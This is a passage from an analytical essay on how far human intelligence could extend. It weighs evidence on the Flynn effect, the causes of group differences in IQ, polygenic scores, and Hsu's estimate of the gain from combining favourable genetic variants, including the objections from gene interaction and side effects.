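General ability might well help someone find a problem, recognise a result and write it up, but it seems less relevant to resubmitting a rejected paper. So the figure of 25 is better read as the output of someone with eight advantages than as the effect of higher intelligence. If the eight skills were unrelated, and being 50% above average in each meant being one standard deviation above, only about one researcher in 2.5 million would be that good at all eight. Such people would be much more common if the skills were correlated, as mental abilities are.

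The model also can't be extrapolated indefinitely, because a chance can't exceed 1. Nobody can be 50% better at a step that the average researcher clears four times out of five. If the average chance were one half at every step, a perfect researcher would finish 2⁸ = 256 times as many papers as the average researcher from the same number of attempts, and that would be the maximum. The researcher could only go further by attempting more problems or harder ones, which the model leaves out.

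Shockley also suggested that thinking itself might multiply small advantages, because ideas combine through networks of associations. For example, someone who can keep five ideas in mind at once can form five different sets of four, while someone who can keep six in mind can form 15, so 20% more capacity gives three times as many combinations. Whether discovery works like this is hard to test, and most combinations of ideas are presumably useless.

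### Opportunity, effort, personality and luck

Scientists' output can be very unequal even when their ability is equal. Several readers of the blog post on Shockley's paper pointed to accumulated advantage, the tendency of early success to bring grants, students and better jobs, which bring more success. In a simple model, two equally able scientists start with one paper each, and each new paper goes to one of them with a chance proportional to the number they already have. After many papers, there is an even chance that luck alone will have given one of them at least three times as many as the other.

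The shape of the distribution can help distinguish between some explanations. In *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, Joo, Aguinis and Bradley sort distributions of individual output into four kinds and link each to a different mechanism. They attribute a lognormal shape, for example, to growth in proportion to what someone already has, and a tail that falls off exponentially to steady growth at rates that differ between people. But a lognormal shape can also arise when output depends on the product of several skills, so we can't identify the cause from the shape alone. Collaboration makes the cause even harder to identify, because a scientist who writes badly can find a co-author who writes well.

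Accumulated advantage can explain why a test at 13 predicts a patent at 40 only if the test, or something that goes with it, provided the first advantage. This is possible, because talent searches tell children and their parents that the child is exceptional, and direct some children to special courses. Two 25-year studies found that precocious children who had skipped ahead at school, or had taken more advanced courses, produced more scientific publications than equally able children who had not. However, the children were not randomly assigned to these opportunities, and keener children probably sought them out. The effect of ability need not come from family background either, since people with higher polygenic scores tend to stay in school longer than their siblings with lower scores.

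Ability was not enough for eminence. Bernstein, Lubinski and Benbow (2019), in *Psychological Constellations Assessed at Age 13 Predict Distinct Forms of Eminence*, judged that 12% of 677 precocious children had become eminent by age 50. They defined eminence by rare accomplishments, such as a highly influential career. Among 605 of the STEM doctoral students, 20% had become eminent. These students had already chosen a field, got into one of the best programmes and shown that they would work at it, so it isn't surprising that a larger share of them became eminent.

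Within the doctoral group, those who became leaders in STEM had been more interested in science and less in other things, and gave more time to their careers. They also scored higher on scales for self-confidence, dominance and "creative personality". Some of the ablest people in SMPY did not want to work long hours even in an ideal job. Lubinski and Benbow think exceptional performers have more of the ordinary qualities that contribute to success, rather than a unique quality. This fits Shockley's model quite well. Higher ability would then raise what a person could achieve, while interest, effort and circumstances would determine how much of it they do achieve.

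### John von Neumann as a case report

We can learn little from these studies about ability beyond +4 SD, so writers on the subject turn to John von Neumann, who contributed to set theory, quantum mechanics, game theory and the design of computers. The mathematician George Pólya recalled that when he mentioned an unproved theorem in a lecture, von Neumann, then a student, thought for five minutes and wrote a proof on the blackboard. Herman Goldstine, who worked on computers with von Neumann, described him reciting the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* from memory until asked to stop. The physicist Hans Bethe wondered whether a brain like von Neumann's belonged to a species superior to humans.

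Doctors publish case reports on single patients because one case can show that something happens. Von Neumann's case shows that a human brain, built from ordinary human DNA and running on about as much power as a dim light bulb, can combine speed and memory like his with original work in many fields. This is evidence against the view that human ability stops at the level of a typical professor. The witnesses are unusually good, since Wigner, Bethe and Pólya were among the ablest scientists of the century and had many brilliant colleagues to compare him with.

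A case report can't show how common something is or what caused it. Hsu's +6 SD for von Neumann is only a guess, and people told many of the stories after he was famous, when they had forgotten his unimpressive days. He grew up in a wealthy Budapest family with private tutors, so we can't separate the effects of his genes from those of his upbringing. And we don't hear about people who were equally quick but died young, never went to school or spent their lives on something else, so his case is weak evidence about how reliably such ability leads to achievement.

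Wigner admired von Neumann's quickness more than anyone else's, but thought Einstein understood things more deeply and was more original. If Wigner was right, even a perfect ranking by test score might have put von Neumann first without predicting who would discover general relativity.

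## Changes between generations and differences between populations

Average scores on intelligence tests rose during the twentieth century in nearly every country with good data. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it systematically in the 1980s. Populations change very little genetically in a few generations, so the rise gives some idea of how much the environment alone can change a population's average score.

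### The rise in test scores

Test publishers reset the average to 100 whenever they revise a test, which hides the rise in scores. Researchers can measure the rise by giving the same people an old test and a new one. If a class averages 100 on a new test but 106 on one from 20 years earlier, the population has gained about 3 points a decade. Researchers can also compare the scores of conscripts in armies that give the same unchanged test to each generation of young men.

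Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, combined 271 samples with almost 4 million people from 31 countries, covering the years 1909 to 2013. The average gains differed by type of test:

| Type of test | IQ points gained per decade |
|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | 4.1 |
| Spatial ability | 3.0 |
| Full test batteries | 2.8 |
| Acquired knowledge | 2.1 |

Scores on full batteries rose by 2.8 points a decade, or about 29 points (2 SD) over the period. They rose by about 7 points a decade between the two world wars but by only 2 a decade during the Second World War. Adults gained more than children. Earlier studies had found strong gains in countries including Germany, Japan, Spain and Kenya, and weaker ones in Britain, the United States and Brazil.

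By the standards of 2013, the average person of 1909 would have an IQ of about 71, and nearly half of that generation would score below 70, the usual cut-off for intellectual disability. Yet that generation ran railways and universities, so a 29-point gap between generations evidently means something different from a 29-point gap between two people today.

### Declining scores and the Norwegian brothers

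The rise in test scores has slowed or reversed in many rich countries. Pietschnig and Voracek found that gains in acquired knowledge almost stopped between 1987 and 2011, though fluid reasoning scores still rose about 2 points a decade. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* reports that scores in the United States rose 1.2 points a decade on the latest version of the main adult test, down from the usual 3. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men, cites a review that found declines in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012.

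Some researchers attributed the decline to genes. They argued that genetic potential would fall if less able parents had more children, and that better schools and food could have hidden the fall until those improvements ran out. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg tested this idea in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), using the test scores of Norwegian conscripts born between 1962 and 1991. Average scores rose with each year of birth until 1975 and then fell.

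Bratsberg and Rogeberg compared full brothers because older and younger brothers have equally good genes on average. If the decline happened because different kinds of families were having children, it would appear between families but not between brothers.

*Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2019) compared trends within and between families in two ways. The first method assumed that brothers vary randomly around a family average, and adjusted for birth order because later-born sons tend to score lower. It showed a rise, a turning point and a decline within families, but the decline was much smaller than the one between families. The second method used families whose first two children were boys. It also adjusted for the tendency of a top scorer's brother to score closer to the average, for changes over time in the birth-order gap, and for a growing number of missing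 scores, mostly from men with low-scoring brothers. With these adjustments, the trends within and between families matched.

This is strong evidence against a genetic cause. It also counts against immigration as the cause, since a changing mix of families can't make brothers differ. But the close match depends on the adjustments, and the method can't show which part of the environment changed. Bratsberg and Rogeberg found no sign that less able Norwegian men had more children; if anything, more able men did.

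### How much schooling raises scores

Longer schooling is the best-supported cause of higher scores. Able children stay in education longer, so researchers look for situations in which something other than ability decided how much schooling people got. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined 142 estimates from more than 600,000 people. Three kinds of comparison gave quite different results:

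| Comparison | IQ points per extra year |
|---|---|
| Children just old enough to start school and children just too young | 5.2 |
| People before and after a rise in the school-leaving age | 2.1 |
| People with different amounts of education but the same earlier test score | 1.2 |

Between 1955 and 1972, the Norwegian government raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different areas. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes a study of more than 100,000 men that used these differences in timing to estimate the effect of schooling. It estimated a gain of 3.7 IQ points for each extra year of schooling, measured at age 19, which is higher than the average for studies of this type.

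Comparing people with the same earlier score is the least reliable method. A childhood test is an imperfect measure of ability at the start of university, so adjusting for it removes only part of the initial difference in ability between those who go and those who don't. The rest looks like an effect of education. In *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024) corrected for this in British data, and for an adult test that was too easy to separate the best performers. The estimated gain from a year of higher education fell to 0.4 points.

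### Iodine, lead and malnutrition

Early deprivation can lower IQ by as much as several years of schooling raise it. The developing brain needs thyroid hormone, which the body makes from iodine, and American salt producers began adding iodine to salt in 1924. James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil compared men born before and after this change, in areas with more and less natural iodine. They had no IQ scores, so they looked at whether the wartime army sent recruits to its air forces, which required higher test scores. In 2017 they estimated that iodised salt had added about 15 IQ points in the most deficient quarter of the population, which would account for roughly one decade of the American Flynn effect.

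Lead does harm even at low levels. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled data on 1,333 children from seven long-term studies. A rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 30 micrograms per decilitre was associated with a loss of about 7 IQ points, and more than half of that loss occurred below 10 micrograms. Children with more lead in their blood also tended to be poorer, so the estimate depends on how well the team adjusted for family circumstances. Falling lead exposure can't explain the early part of the Flynn effect, because leaded petrol was spreading while scores rose.

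The evidence on malnutrition is mixed. In Barbados, Janina Galler and colleagues found that children who had suffered serious malnutrition in their first year scored about 12 points below their classmates, though their homes were also worse in other ways. But Dutch men whose mothers had gone hungry while pregnant with them during the famine of 1944–45 did as well on army tests at 19 as other Dutch men. A few months of hunger before birth, with enough food afterwards, seems to have done little lasting damage to their scores.

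### How a highly heritable trait can change so much

Better food helped Europeans grow almost 2 SD taller, but the children of tall parents were still taller than their classmates, so height could remain highly heritable.

The rise in IQ seemed more puzzling because it appeared to require an implausibly large change in surroundings. *Heritability Estimates Versus Large Environmental Effects* (Flynn and Dickens, 2001) reports gains of 9 to 20 points in a generation in country after country. If heritability is 0.75, surroundings account for a quarter of the variance, which corresponds to an SD of 15 × √0.25 = 7.5 points. A 20-point gain would then require average surroundings to improve by 20/7.5 = 2.7 SD, so that a typical child now had better surroundings than 99.6% of children a generation earlier.

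The economist William Dickens proposed that ability and surroundings reinforce each other. He and Flynn illustrate this with basketball. A child who is slightly taller and quicker than average enjoys the game more, practises more, gets into the school team and receives coaching. As with the child who reads more because reading comes easily, the whole advantage counts as genetic in twin studies.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why this solves the puzzle. Let M be a person's ability in a given year t, G their genetic advantage, u that year's luck (a good teacher, say) and M̄ the average ability in society:

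Mₜ = G + bMₜ₋₁ + cM̄ₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Here b is the effect of the surroundings that a person's own ability attracts, and c is the effect of other people's ability. Suppose b = 0.5 and c = 0.3. A lucky year that adds 1 point to a person's ability still adds half a point the next year, and almost nothing after five years. A genetic advantage of 1 point recurs every year, so it builds up to 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 points. This process multiplies the genetic variance by 4, but the variance from luck by only 1/(1 − 0.5²) = 1.33. If genes and luck start with equal variance, heritability will be 4/(4 + 1.33) = 0.75.

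If everyone's surroundings improve permanently by 1 point, this advantage also recurs every year, and everyone is surrounded by more able people. The average therefore eventually rises by 1/(1 − 0.5 − 0.3) = 5 points. Dickens and Flynn call the effect of other people the "social multiplier". A 20-point gain now requires a lasting improvement of only 4 points, which is about 0.6 SD of yearly luck.

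The model also fits other observations, such as the rise in heritability with age and the tendency of gains from enrichment programmes to fade after the programmes end. Critics objected that if people's surroundings had come to match their ability more closely, the spread of IQ should have grown. Dickens and Flynn replied that the match had not become much closer. Nobody has measured the multipliers well enough to know whether they are as large as the model requires. The model also does not specify what started the rise in IQ, though Dickens and Flynn tentatively suggest smaller families, more demanding jobs and more intellectual leisure.

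### Are the gains gains in g?

If g alone had risen, each subtest would have gained in proportion to its loading, which is its correlation with g. A 10-point rise in g would add 8 points to a subtest with a loading of 0.8 but only 5 to one with a loading of 0.5.

In *To g or Not to g?*, Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,187 American twins who had taken three successive versions of a children's test between 1957 and 1999. A model in which only g changed gave a gain of 3.1 points a decade, but eight of the 11 subtests departed from it. Vocabulary gained about 3 points a decade less than the model predicted, and Coding, in which children copy symbols quickly, gained about 3 points more. These figures are rough because the model fitted the data poorly, perhaps because a single factor is too simple.

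The Norwegian army has used the same three tests since 1954. *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal* (Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree, 2025) found that the rise in scores up to 1993 came mainly from puzzles with shapes, and the later decline from word and number tests. It could not attribute either the rise or the decline to a change in the general factor. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* mentions two explanations for the decline: the vocabulary test has gone out of date, and young men now use their devices for arithmetic. The comparison of brothers is still good evidence that surroundings caused the decline, but Norwegians may have lost particular skills while keeping their general ability.

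Another possibility is that people increasingly specialise. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold* (2024) attributes some of the declines to weakening correlations between tests. However, *Executive function Flynn effects* (2026) reports slightly stronger correlations among older Europeans, with considerable differences between countries.

Some psychologists call gains that don't follow g "hollow". Giangrande and colleagues reject this, pointing out that the harm from iodine deficiency doesn't follow g exactly either, and nobody dismisses it. Their reply is fair if the question is whether the gains matter to people's lives. But to judge how intelligent a mind can be, we need to know whether practice on one kind of puzzle carries over to other problems. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* gives some reason to doubt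 that it does, since among 1,091 older Scots, extra schooling was associated with better scores on particular tests but not with higher g.

### Differences between countries and ancestry groups

Average scores also differ between countries, but the most widely quoted figures are unreliable. In 2002 the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen published average IQs for 185 countries. They had test results for only 81 and guessed the rest from neighbouring countries. Their lowest figure, for Equatorial Guinea, came from children in a Spanish home for the developmentally disabled. In later versions of Lynn's data, Angola's figure came from 19 people, Eritrea's from children in orphanages and Somalia's from refugees in a Kenyan camp.

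Lynn also chose between studies inconsistently. He put the average for sub-Saharan Africa at about 70 or lower, while Jelte Wicherts, Conor Dolan and Han van der Maas, who searched the literature systematically, arrived at about 80. Brookings' *A Response to Recent Critics of Dickens and Flynn* (2016) cites their review as evidence that average scores in black populations vary with social status and with a country's income. Children who rarely see printed puzzles may also score low for reasons that have little to do with how well they reason. Part of the gap between rich and poor countries is probably real, in the sense that children with less schooling and worse health also do worse on school tests, but how large a part is uncertain.

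In 2001, Flynn and Dickens put the average IQ gap between white and black Americans at 15 points. They later estimated that black Americans had closed 4 to 7 points of the gap between 1972 and 2002. The psychologists Philippe Rushton and Arthur Jensen disputed that estimate. Even with a 15-point gap, about 16% of the lower-scoring group would score above the average of the higher-scoring group.

### The hereditarian position

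Hereditarians hold that genes cause a substantial part of such gaps. Rushton and Jensen attributed half or more of the American gap to genes. They argued that IQ is highly heritable in both groups and that the gap remains when parents have similar incomes and education. They also cited a Minnesota study in which black children with white adoptive parents scored lower as teenagers than white adoptees did. *Genes, Heritability, 'Race', and Intelligence* recounts Richard Herrnstein's related 1971 argument about social class, that Americans were separating into a rich, intelligent stratum and a poor, less intelligent one because similar people marry each other. In 1994, he and Charles Murray published *The Bell Curve*, which left open how much genes contribute to racial gaps.

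Heritability within groups can't show that a difference between groups is genetic. In a 1970 example from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, someone sows one handful from a bag of varied seed in rich soil and another in poor soil. Each plot has uniform soil, so the differences in height within a plot are entirely genetic and heritability is 1. But the difference in average height between the plots comes entirely from the soil. The Flynn effect is a real example, because heritability is high within each generation but the difference between generations is environmental.

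Jensen answered this in 1973 by calculating that, at a heritability of 75%, environment could explain the whole gap only if the average black American's environment were as bad as the worst 1% of white Americans' environments. But by the same arithmetic, the Flynn effect could not have happened. *Missing compared to what?* adds that Herrnstein and Murray adopted a heritability of 60%, although geneticists had published estimates near 30% twelve years earlier. A lower heritability further weakens Jensen's argument, while Lewontin's example holds at any heritability.

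The philosopher Ned Block points out in *How heritability misleads about race* that the observed 15-point IQ gap between black and white Americans is compatible with a genetic advantage for black Americans. Their environment might lower their average by more than 15 points, with genes offsetting part of the loss. Block doesn't claim that this is likely.

The direct evidence about what causes group differences in IQ is weak. Parents with equal incomes can still differ in wealth, neighbourhood and how other people treat their children. In the Minnesota adoption study, the black children had joined their families later than the white children and had lived in more homes beforehand. Klaus Eyferth found that in post-war Germany, the children of black American soldiers and the children of white ones both had an average IQ of about 97. This fits an environmental explanation, but the army had screened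 its recruits, so the fathers were not typical.

Most geneticists reject the hereditarian conclusion for these reasons, and because most human genetic variation lies within populations and racial categories poorly describe the variation between them. They can reject it without claiming that every population has exactly the same genetic average. Chance alone would produce some differences in any trait influenced by thousands of genetic variants, but nobody can yet measure those differences for intelligence or determine their direction.

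### Why polygenic scores can't rank populations

Comparing average polygenic scores would not settle the matter, because the scores predict less well outside the population that supplied the data. The embryo-screening company's score described earlier relies on European data. Among American children, it kept 66% of its effect in African Americans and 59% in East Asian Americans. An effect 66% as large explains only about 44% as much of the variance.

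Much of the loss occurs because many of the variants in a score are only markers for nearby variants that affect the trait. Over many generations, the shuffling of DNA can separate a marker from the variant it tracks, so a marker that is reliable in Europeans may be nearly useless in people of African descent. A European GWAS can also miss variants that are rare in Europe and common elsewhere, and a variant's effect may depend on the environment.

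These problems distort averages even more than individual predictions. Suppose a variant worth 0.3 IQ points per copy has a frequency of 50% in each of two populations, but its marker has a frequency of 50% in one and 30% in the other. The populations' average scores will differ by 2 × (0.5 − 0.3) × 0.3 = 0.12 points, although the variant causes no difference between them. Such errors would largely cancel over thousands of markers if they were random, but they may not be, because the markers all come from studies of one population. Any population stratification left in the GWAS can also push many of the estimated effects in the same direction.

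Geneticists have seen this happen with height. In 2017 Alicia Martin and colleagues found that scores from European data wrongly predicted that West Africans would be much shorter than Europeans. Other teams had reported that northern Europeans carry more height-increasing variants than southern Europeans because of natural selection. When two groups repeated the analysis with UK Biobank data in 2019, most of the evidence disappeared. Intelligence is probably more exposed to this problem than height, as the adjustments for birthplace showed.

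Checking a score in siblings doesn't solve the problem, because populations differ in their surroundings as well as their DNA, and no sibling comparison can separate the effects of surroundings and DNA on the difference between populations.

### What this adds about the human range

The Flynn effect shows that any one generation's average score is not a biological limit on how well people can do on these tests. It is weaker evidence about the top of the range. In Denmark, the gains from the 1950s to the 1980s were largest among low scorers, as one would expect if better schools and health mainly removed disadvantages. But Jonathan Wai and Martha Putallaz found in 2011 that American children in the top 5% had also gained, mainly in mathematics. Neither result covers people at +4 SD, and nobody has shown that scientists of von Neumann's ability have become more common.

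Hsu's argument doesn't depend on why populations differ. Even if every gap between countries and ancestry groups were environmental, the variants that directly affect intelligence would still have the same effects. But researchers have estimated those effects under present conditions, mostly in people of European ancestry in rich countries. If schooling, health or the influence of other people changed as much as they did in the last century, adding up today's estimates could give a total that is too high or too low.

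## Calculating how far existing variants could raise intelligence

Hsu's figure of roughly 100 SD comes from calculating how thousands of small effects combine. Everyone inherits a mixture of favourable and unfavourable variants. With so many variants, nearly everyone's share of favourable ones is close to the average, just as 10,000 coin tosses almost always give between 4,800 and 5,200 heads. Very able people therefore have only slightly more favourable variants than average, and still lack a great many.

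Hsu estimates that about 10,000 variants affect intelligence, and that each SD of ability corresponds to about 100 extra favourable ones. Von Neumann, at +6 SD, would then have had about 600 more favourable variants than the average person, and someone with all 10,000 would be roughly 100 SD above average. In an essay for Nautilus, Hsu converted this into an IQ of more than 1,000, "if the scale were to continue to have meaning".

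### Where the figure of 10,000 variants came from

Hsu's team compared the DNA of several thousand people, pair by pair. Two people typically differed at about 261,000 of the measured places, give or take 1,500. If many variants affect a trait, people with very different heights or test scores should differ at slightly more places than people with similar ones. The team found about 40 extra differences for each standard deviation between two people in either height or cognitive ability.

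If each of N places in the genome has a harmful variant with frequency p, the number of harmful variants per person has an SD of about √(pN). If this SD is 40 and p is 0.1 to 0.2, N is 8,000 to 16,000, which Hsu rounds to 10,000.

Even after averaging over many pairs, random fluctuations in the estimate came to between 50 and 100 differences, more than the 40 that the team was trying to measure. Hsu argues that the result still sets an upper limit not much above 10,000 variants, because many more would have produced a clear signal. That limit seems too low to us. The number of variants grows with the square of the signal, so 100 differences per SD, which is at most twice the noise, would mean 50,000 to 100,000 variants. A later method, applied to education, gave a number similar to 10,000, which is better support for that figure.

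The team also noticed that two people of below-average height or ability tended to differ at more places in their DNA than two people above average. This makes sense if the rarer version of a variant usually lowers the trait. Two people who each carry 1,100 of these rare versions will mostly carry them in different places, so they will differ more than two people who carry 900 each.

### The distance to a person with no harmful variants

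Suppose that N places affect intelligence equally and that each person has one copy of each. (People really have two, which would multiply the distances below by 1.4.) Each copy is harmful with probability p. The number of harmful variants then averages Np and has an SD of √(Np(1 − p)). Someone with none has Np fewer than average, so their distance from the average in genetic SDs is:

Np / √(Np(1 − p)) = √(Np/(1 − p))

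For 10,000 places, this gives:

| Frequency of harmful variants | Average number carried | Genetic SDs above average with none | Trait SDs, at a heritability of 0.5 | Trait SDs, with unequal effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 100 | 71 | 50 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 50 | 35 | 25 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 33 | 24 | 17 |
| 1% | 100 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Hsu's figure of 100 SDs matches the top row because his calculation leaves out the variants' frequency "for simplicity". But his estimate of N assumed frequencies of 10% to 20%, which give only 33 to 50 genetic SDs.

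The fourth column converts genetic SDs into trait SDs by multiplying by about 0.71, the square root of heritability. At heritabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, which seemed compatible with the evidence, 33 genetic SDs would equal 18 and 28 trait SDs, respectively.

The last column allows for some variants having larger effects than others. A variant twice as strong contributes twice as much to the total gain but four times as much to the variance, so a few strong variants make the total gain smaller relative to the ordinary spread. To account for this, the distance is multiplied by the average effect divided by the square root of the average squared effect. This factor is 0.71 if effects follow an exponential distribution, with many weak variants and few strong ones. It is 0.58 if a tenth of the variants are ten times as strong as the rest.

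When harmful variants are rare, the distance is close to the square root of the number an average person carries. If each variant had a frequency of 0.1%, about one person in 22,000 would carry none, so hundreds of thousands of such people would be alive today, and they would not be extraordinary. At 10%, the chance of carrying none is about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁸, so no such person has ever lived.

On the additive model, existing variation has an upper bound, which is the total gain from replacing every harmful variant. We don't know where that bound is, and the pseudonymous writer Gwern states in *embryo editing* that gene editing "has no known upper bound" within existing variation.

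### Why effects look additive among ordinary people

All these distances assume that each variant has the same effect regardless of a person's other variants. Genes often interact, yet most of the genetic variance in ordinary populations looks additive. Hsu attributes this to harmful variants being fairly rare. If 1% of people carry one variant and 1% carry another, only about one person in 10,000 carries both, so even a strong interaction between them hardly affects the differences between people.

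Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008), in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, calculated how much variance would look additive under many kinds of interaction. In one of their examples, a trait depends entirely on how well two places in the genome match:

| | CC | Cc | cc |
|---|---|---|---|
| BB | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bb | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bb | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Neither B nor C is good in itself. When both versions at each place are equally common, none of the variance is additive. But when one version at each place has a frequency of 10%, 88% of the variance is additive, because nearly everyone has the same DNA at the other place.

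Hill and colleagues expect most variants to have one rare version, and find that additive effects usually account for over half of the genetic variance and often for nearly all of it. Across 86 traits in Australian twins, the average correlation was 0.58 for identical twins and 0.29 for fraternal twins, the two-to-one ratio that additive effects would produce. *Epistasis Is a Major Determinant of the Additive Genetic Variance in Mimulus* reports that the variance in monkeyflowers was also mostly additive, despite substantial interactions between genes.

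The matching example also shows why adding up effects is risky. Suppose B and c are the common versions, each at 90%, so that most people have BBcc and score 0. A geneticist would correctly find that b and C each go with higher scores. Adding the two estimated effects predicts a score of about 3 for someone with bbCC, but the actual score is 0.

Huang and Mackay (2016), in *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis*, make the objection more general. When geneticists divide up the variance, they first fit a straight line relating the trait to the number of copies of each variant that people carry, and count only what the line misses as dominance or interaction. The additive share therefore comes out large under almost any kind of gene action. When Huang and Mackay analyzed data on human height by fitting either dominance or interactions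 between randomly paired variants first, each appeared to explain even more of the variance than additive effects had. A large additive share is useful for predicting the resemblance between relatives, but it doesn't show that the genes themselves act additively.

### Whether additivity would hold much further out

In *Epistasis vs additivity* (2011), Hsu quotes the geneticist James Crow, who compared small genetic effects to the first term of a Taylor series. A smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, and similarly the combined effect of small genetic differences is close to the sum of their separate effects. This is a good reason to expect additivity among ordinary people, but not in someone 33 SD from the average.

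Suppose that a genetic advantage of x SDs really raises ability by x − 0.01x² (the 0.01 is invented):

| Sum of the estimated effects, in SDs | 3 | 6 | 10 | 33 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual gain, in SDs | 2.9 | 5.6 | 9 | 22 | 25 | 0 |

At 3 SD the curve falls only 3% below the straight line, which a study of a few thousand people could not detect. At 100 SD the shortfall cancels the whole gain. The curve could also bend upwards. *Estimating directional epistasis* explains that selection works better when variants reinforce one another and worse when they counteract one another, and nobody knows which is more common for intelligence.

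Breeders have changed some traits a great deal. Maize lines bred for high and low oil content, for example, now differ by 32 of the original SDs. Barton (2016), in *How does epistasis influence the response to selection?*, explains how this can happen even when genes interact. Very many genotypes produce the same value of a trait, so selection on the trait changes the frequency of each variant only slightly. In a simulation with 3,000 loci and strong interactions, selection raised the average by about 11 genetic SDs in 100 generations, yet the additive variance ended up only 25% lower than without selection.

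Paixao and Barton (2016), in *The effect of gene interactions on the long-term response to selection*, studied how far selection can eventually raise a trait when genes interact. According to Barton's summary, random interactions change the total gain only modestly, but interactions that systematically weaken the gains reduce the total. In the simulations in *Family-based selection*, interactions slowed the response, but the population reached about the same level after 100 generations as without them.

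These results are stronger evidence for large gains through gradual selection than for Hsu's sum. Breeders choose new parents in every generation, so a variant that stops helping as the rest of the genome changes loses its advantage. Hsu's ideal person would combine all the variants that help today, in a genome unlike any in which researchers have measured their effects. Barton notes that a variant's effect can reverse as other variants become more common, and that an amino acid (a building block of proteins) can be harmless in one species and lethal in a close relative.

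Yeast gives some idea of how much gene interaction can go undetected in a population. *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits* describes a cross of several strains in which genes explained 95% to 99% of the variance in ten traits, but purely additive effects explained only 38% to 76%. Variants that may be rare in the wild become common when a few strains are crossed, so interactions between them show up. Interactions would also show up in a person who carried thousands of variants that few people now carry together.

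### Why harmful variants persist

If so many variants are harmful, it may seem odd that natural selection hasn't removed them. Part of the answer is mutation-selection balance: mutation keeps producing harmful variants while selection keeps removing them. Let μ be the chance that a healthy copy mutates in one generation, and s the fraction by which each harmful copy reduces its carrier's number of children. Mutation adds about μ to the variant's frequency in each generation and selection takes away about sp, so the frequency settles at:

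p = μ/s

If mutation disables one in 100,000 copies of a gene each generation, and each disabled copy reduces its carrier's number of children by 1%, then disabled copies will settle at a frequency of 0.1%. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* notes that most mutations affecting a trait are probably harmful to survival or reproduction, directly or through their effects on other traits, and usually disappear quickly.

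This balance explains rare variants much better than common ones. A single DNA letter mutates only about once in 100 million copies, so new mutations could keep a harmful letter at a frequency of 10% only if its carriers had about one fewer child in every 10 million. Selection that weak has practically no effect, so common variants must have spread largely by chance, or because they had some advantage. Yet common variants account for the largest distances in the table.

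*Myers’ Race Car Versus The General Fitness Factor* (Alexander, 2016) discusses the "modal genome", which has the most common human DNA letter at every position and so lacks the rare harmful variants. Making one would not require knowing which variants affect intelligence. If genetic health depends mainly on having few harmful mutations, a person with this genome should be unusually healthy.

It is unclear whether a person with the modal genome, which has the most common variant at every position, would be unusually intelligent. Damage to the gene *ANKRD12*, for example, lowers carriers' IQ by 7 points, but it is so rare that it lowers the population's average by just 0.0025 points. Even damage to a thousand genes like it would lower the average by only 2.5 points. A large gain would have to come from the much more numerous variants with weak effects, and the modal genome would also lack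 any rare variants that raise intelligence.

### Side effects on other traits

The biologist PZ Myers, in *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube*, compares Hsu to a novice who designs a car by choosing every part for speed. The car might be very fast, but it would also be unsafe, unreliable and uncomfortable. Myers adds that 10,000 genes are half the human genome, so changing them must affect much else. Hsu was counting variants, several of which can lie near the same gene or between genes. But many variants affect more than one trait, so the objection still stands.

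Alexander replies that intelligent people are healthier on average, which is the opposite of what we would expect if intelligence came at the expense of health. Someone with an IQ of 115 is 20% more likely to live to 76 than someone with an IQ of 100, and genes seem to explain most of the link. A person with an IQ of 150 from a genome designed by Hsu's method should also have about the same trade-offs as someone who has that IQ naturally.

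Hsu's reply, in *Pleiotropy* (2020), is that the genome has room to change many traits independently. He draws on *Genetic architecture of complex traits and disease risk predictors* (2020), in which Yong, Raben and colleagues compared the variants used to predict 21 traits and conditions, including heart disease, several cancers and years of education. They counted two variants as the same if they were less than 4,000 letters apart. With a few exceptions, the regions that predicted different diseases hardly overlapped, so one person could in principle have a low risk of all of them.

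This is weaker evidence for intelligence, which was not among the 21. The method is also designed to select as few variants as possible for each prediction, so it can miss many weak effects that traits share. Other researchers have found much more overlap. *Phenome-wide functional dissection of pleiotropic effects highlights key molecular pathways for human traits* reports that 49% of the variants linked to any of 543 traits in UK Biobank were linked to at least two, and 12% to more than ten, although many of these traits were nearly duplicates. *HOPS* attributes widespread overlap to the very large number of variants that affect each trait.

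Even small side effects could matter if they tend in one direction. Suppose someone changes 1,000 variants to raise intelligence, and each change also alters blood pressure by 0.02 SD. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and blood pressure typically ends up about 0.02 × √1,000 = 0.6 SD from where it started. But if the changes raise blood pressure by an average of just 0.002 SD each, they add up to 2 SD. A designer could leave out the variants with known side effects. Leaving out half of the 1,000 harmful variants in the 10% row would still allow a gain of about 17 genetic SDs, if effects add up. Side effects would therefore reduce the possible gain, but would prevent it only if nearly all the variants had serious ones.

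### An optimum instead of a maximum

A more fundamental difficulty arises if some of the brain's properties work best at an intermediate level. Suppose people reason best when their nerve cells are moderately active, and the average person's cells are 1 SD below the best level of activity. Variants that raise activity would then be associated with higher intelligence, and would in fact make most people more intelligent. But someone 1 SD above average would already be at the best level, someone 2 SD above would reason no better than the average person, and someone with every activity-raising variant would reason much worse.

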